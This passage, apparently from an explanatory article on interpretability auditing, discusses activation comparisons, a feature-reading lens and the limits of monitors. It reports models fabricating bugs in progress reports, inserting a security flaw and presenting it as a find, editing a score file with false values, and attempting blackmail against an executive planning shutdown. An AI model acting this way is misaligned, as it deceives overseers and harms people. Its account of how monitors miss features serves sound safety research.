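The researchers also knew what they were looking for and counted words that matched it. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". Nanda was still very impressed by this result, because many researchers had taken a while to discover the same objective. He was less impressed by the coding result, because he suspects that broad misbehaviour of this kind has a prominent direction that is easy to detect.

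Benchmarks such as *AuditBench* (2026) evaluate auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. Success on such a benchmark counts against the argument only if the planted feature fires rarely in the data the auditor examines.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also run the same inputs through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtract the activations, which cancels out the features that fine-tuning didn't change. In the idealised layer, estimating a new feature's direction to a cosine similarity of 0.8 took about 180 examples when all 100 other features contributed noise. Suppose fine-tuning randomly changes the strength of each of those features by about 10% but leaves their directions alone. The difference in activations on a single example would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the new feature, and averaging the differences over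 ten examples would raise it to 0.95.

Gurnee and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to explain a change in behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when a user interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without asking for reflections. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and the model had to write a progress report. A grader scored each report from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real). Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

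The researchers next looked for the tokens whose lens readings had increased most, and kept 176 that related to ethics and reflection. When they removed the directions for these tokens from the trained model's activations, its dishonesty score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model left its score at 0.25. In another test, which gave the model hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing similar directions raised it only to 0.23.

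This is stronger evidence than finding a suspicious word in a readout, because it links the change in activations to a change in behaviour. But the researchers already had transcripts where the relevant features were active, and they used a word list to select the tokens. A comparison requires fewer examples, but it still requires at least one input that activates the feature, unless fine-tuning has left traces elsewhere.

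### Audits before release

In published audits, researchers often begin with a suspicious transcript and then look inside the model to explain it. This avoids the problem of rarity, because they already have an input on which the relevant features may be active.

Several examples come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When the model failed to find a security flaw, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values.

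In a similar puzzle from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team, and the model ignored them in its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the search results, they found "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had represented the results as an attack. Nanda wrote that this explanation would not have occurred to him on first reading.

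These readings help investigators form hypotheses, but they don't prove why a model acted as it did. The words are also all common, so the cases are consistent with the idea that rare acts can use common features.

Another experiment shows why tests may fail to bring out a dangerous behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it called the situation a test in 71% of them. Gurnee and colleagues then removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. None of the activations from the original test would have come from a blackmail attempt, however many the researchers had recorded.

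Nanda cautions that the intervention may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing that it was in a test, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still thinks such methods have practical value. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple changes to activations worked better than complex methods.

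### How much partial detection is worth

Some researchers hope that interpretability could eventually give much stronger assurance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Both aims require a nearly complete search.

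Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubted that interpretability can become highly reliable without major breakthroughs, partly because of superposition and the errors of current tools. He suggested that "highly reliable" could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Evidence can show that a feature exists, but it is much harder to prove that no dangerous feature does, and he noted that a search might simply have missed one. He held tests of a model's behaviour to the same standard and concluded that they are not highly reliable either.

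One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and wouldn't need to find the hidden feature. In principle, this could work with a dictionary, since running the model on the dictionary's reconstructions would remove features that the dictionary lacks. But the reconstruction may preserve a missing feature through a combination of other latents, as it could with New York City. Someone replied to the suggestion that unwanted information could also survive in the exact strengths of the latents. Another reader doubted that existing explanations account for more than 20–50% of even the small parts of models they cover.

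Nanda still wanted researchers to use interpretability as evidence alongside other methods, and told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. After the global-workspace study, he expected the lens to produce many false positives and miss some important things, but wanted to use it on Google's Gemini models anyway. Anthropic was similarly optimistic in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that the lens, though imperfect, could catch problems that other monitoring misses.

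Partial detection is most useful when a behaviour happens repeatedly. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each occurrence, it will catch at least one of ten occurrences 97% of the time. The monitor protects much less against a single catastrophic act, or against a feature it misses every time for the same reason.

Combining methods also helps more if they don't all miss the same features. Three methods that each detect half of all dangerous features would together detect 87.5% if their failures were independent. But if all three learn from the same data and a feature never fires on that data, they will probably all miss it. Monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out during use could help in that case, because it can catch the model's response after the trigger has occurred, even if nobody knew about the trigger beforehand.
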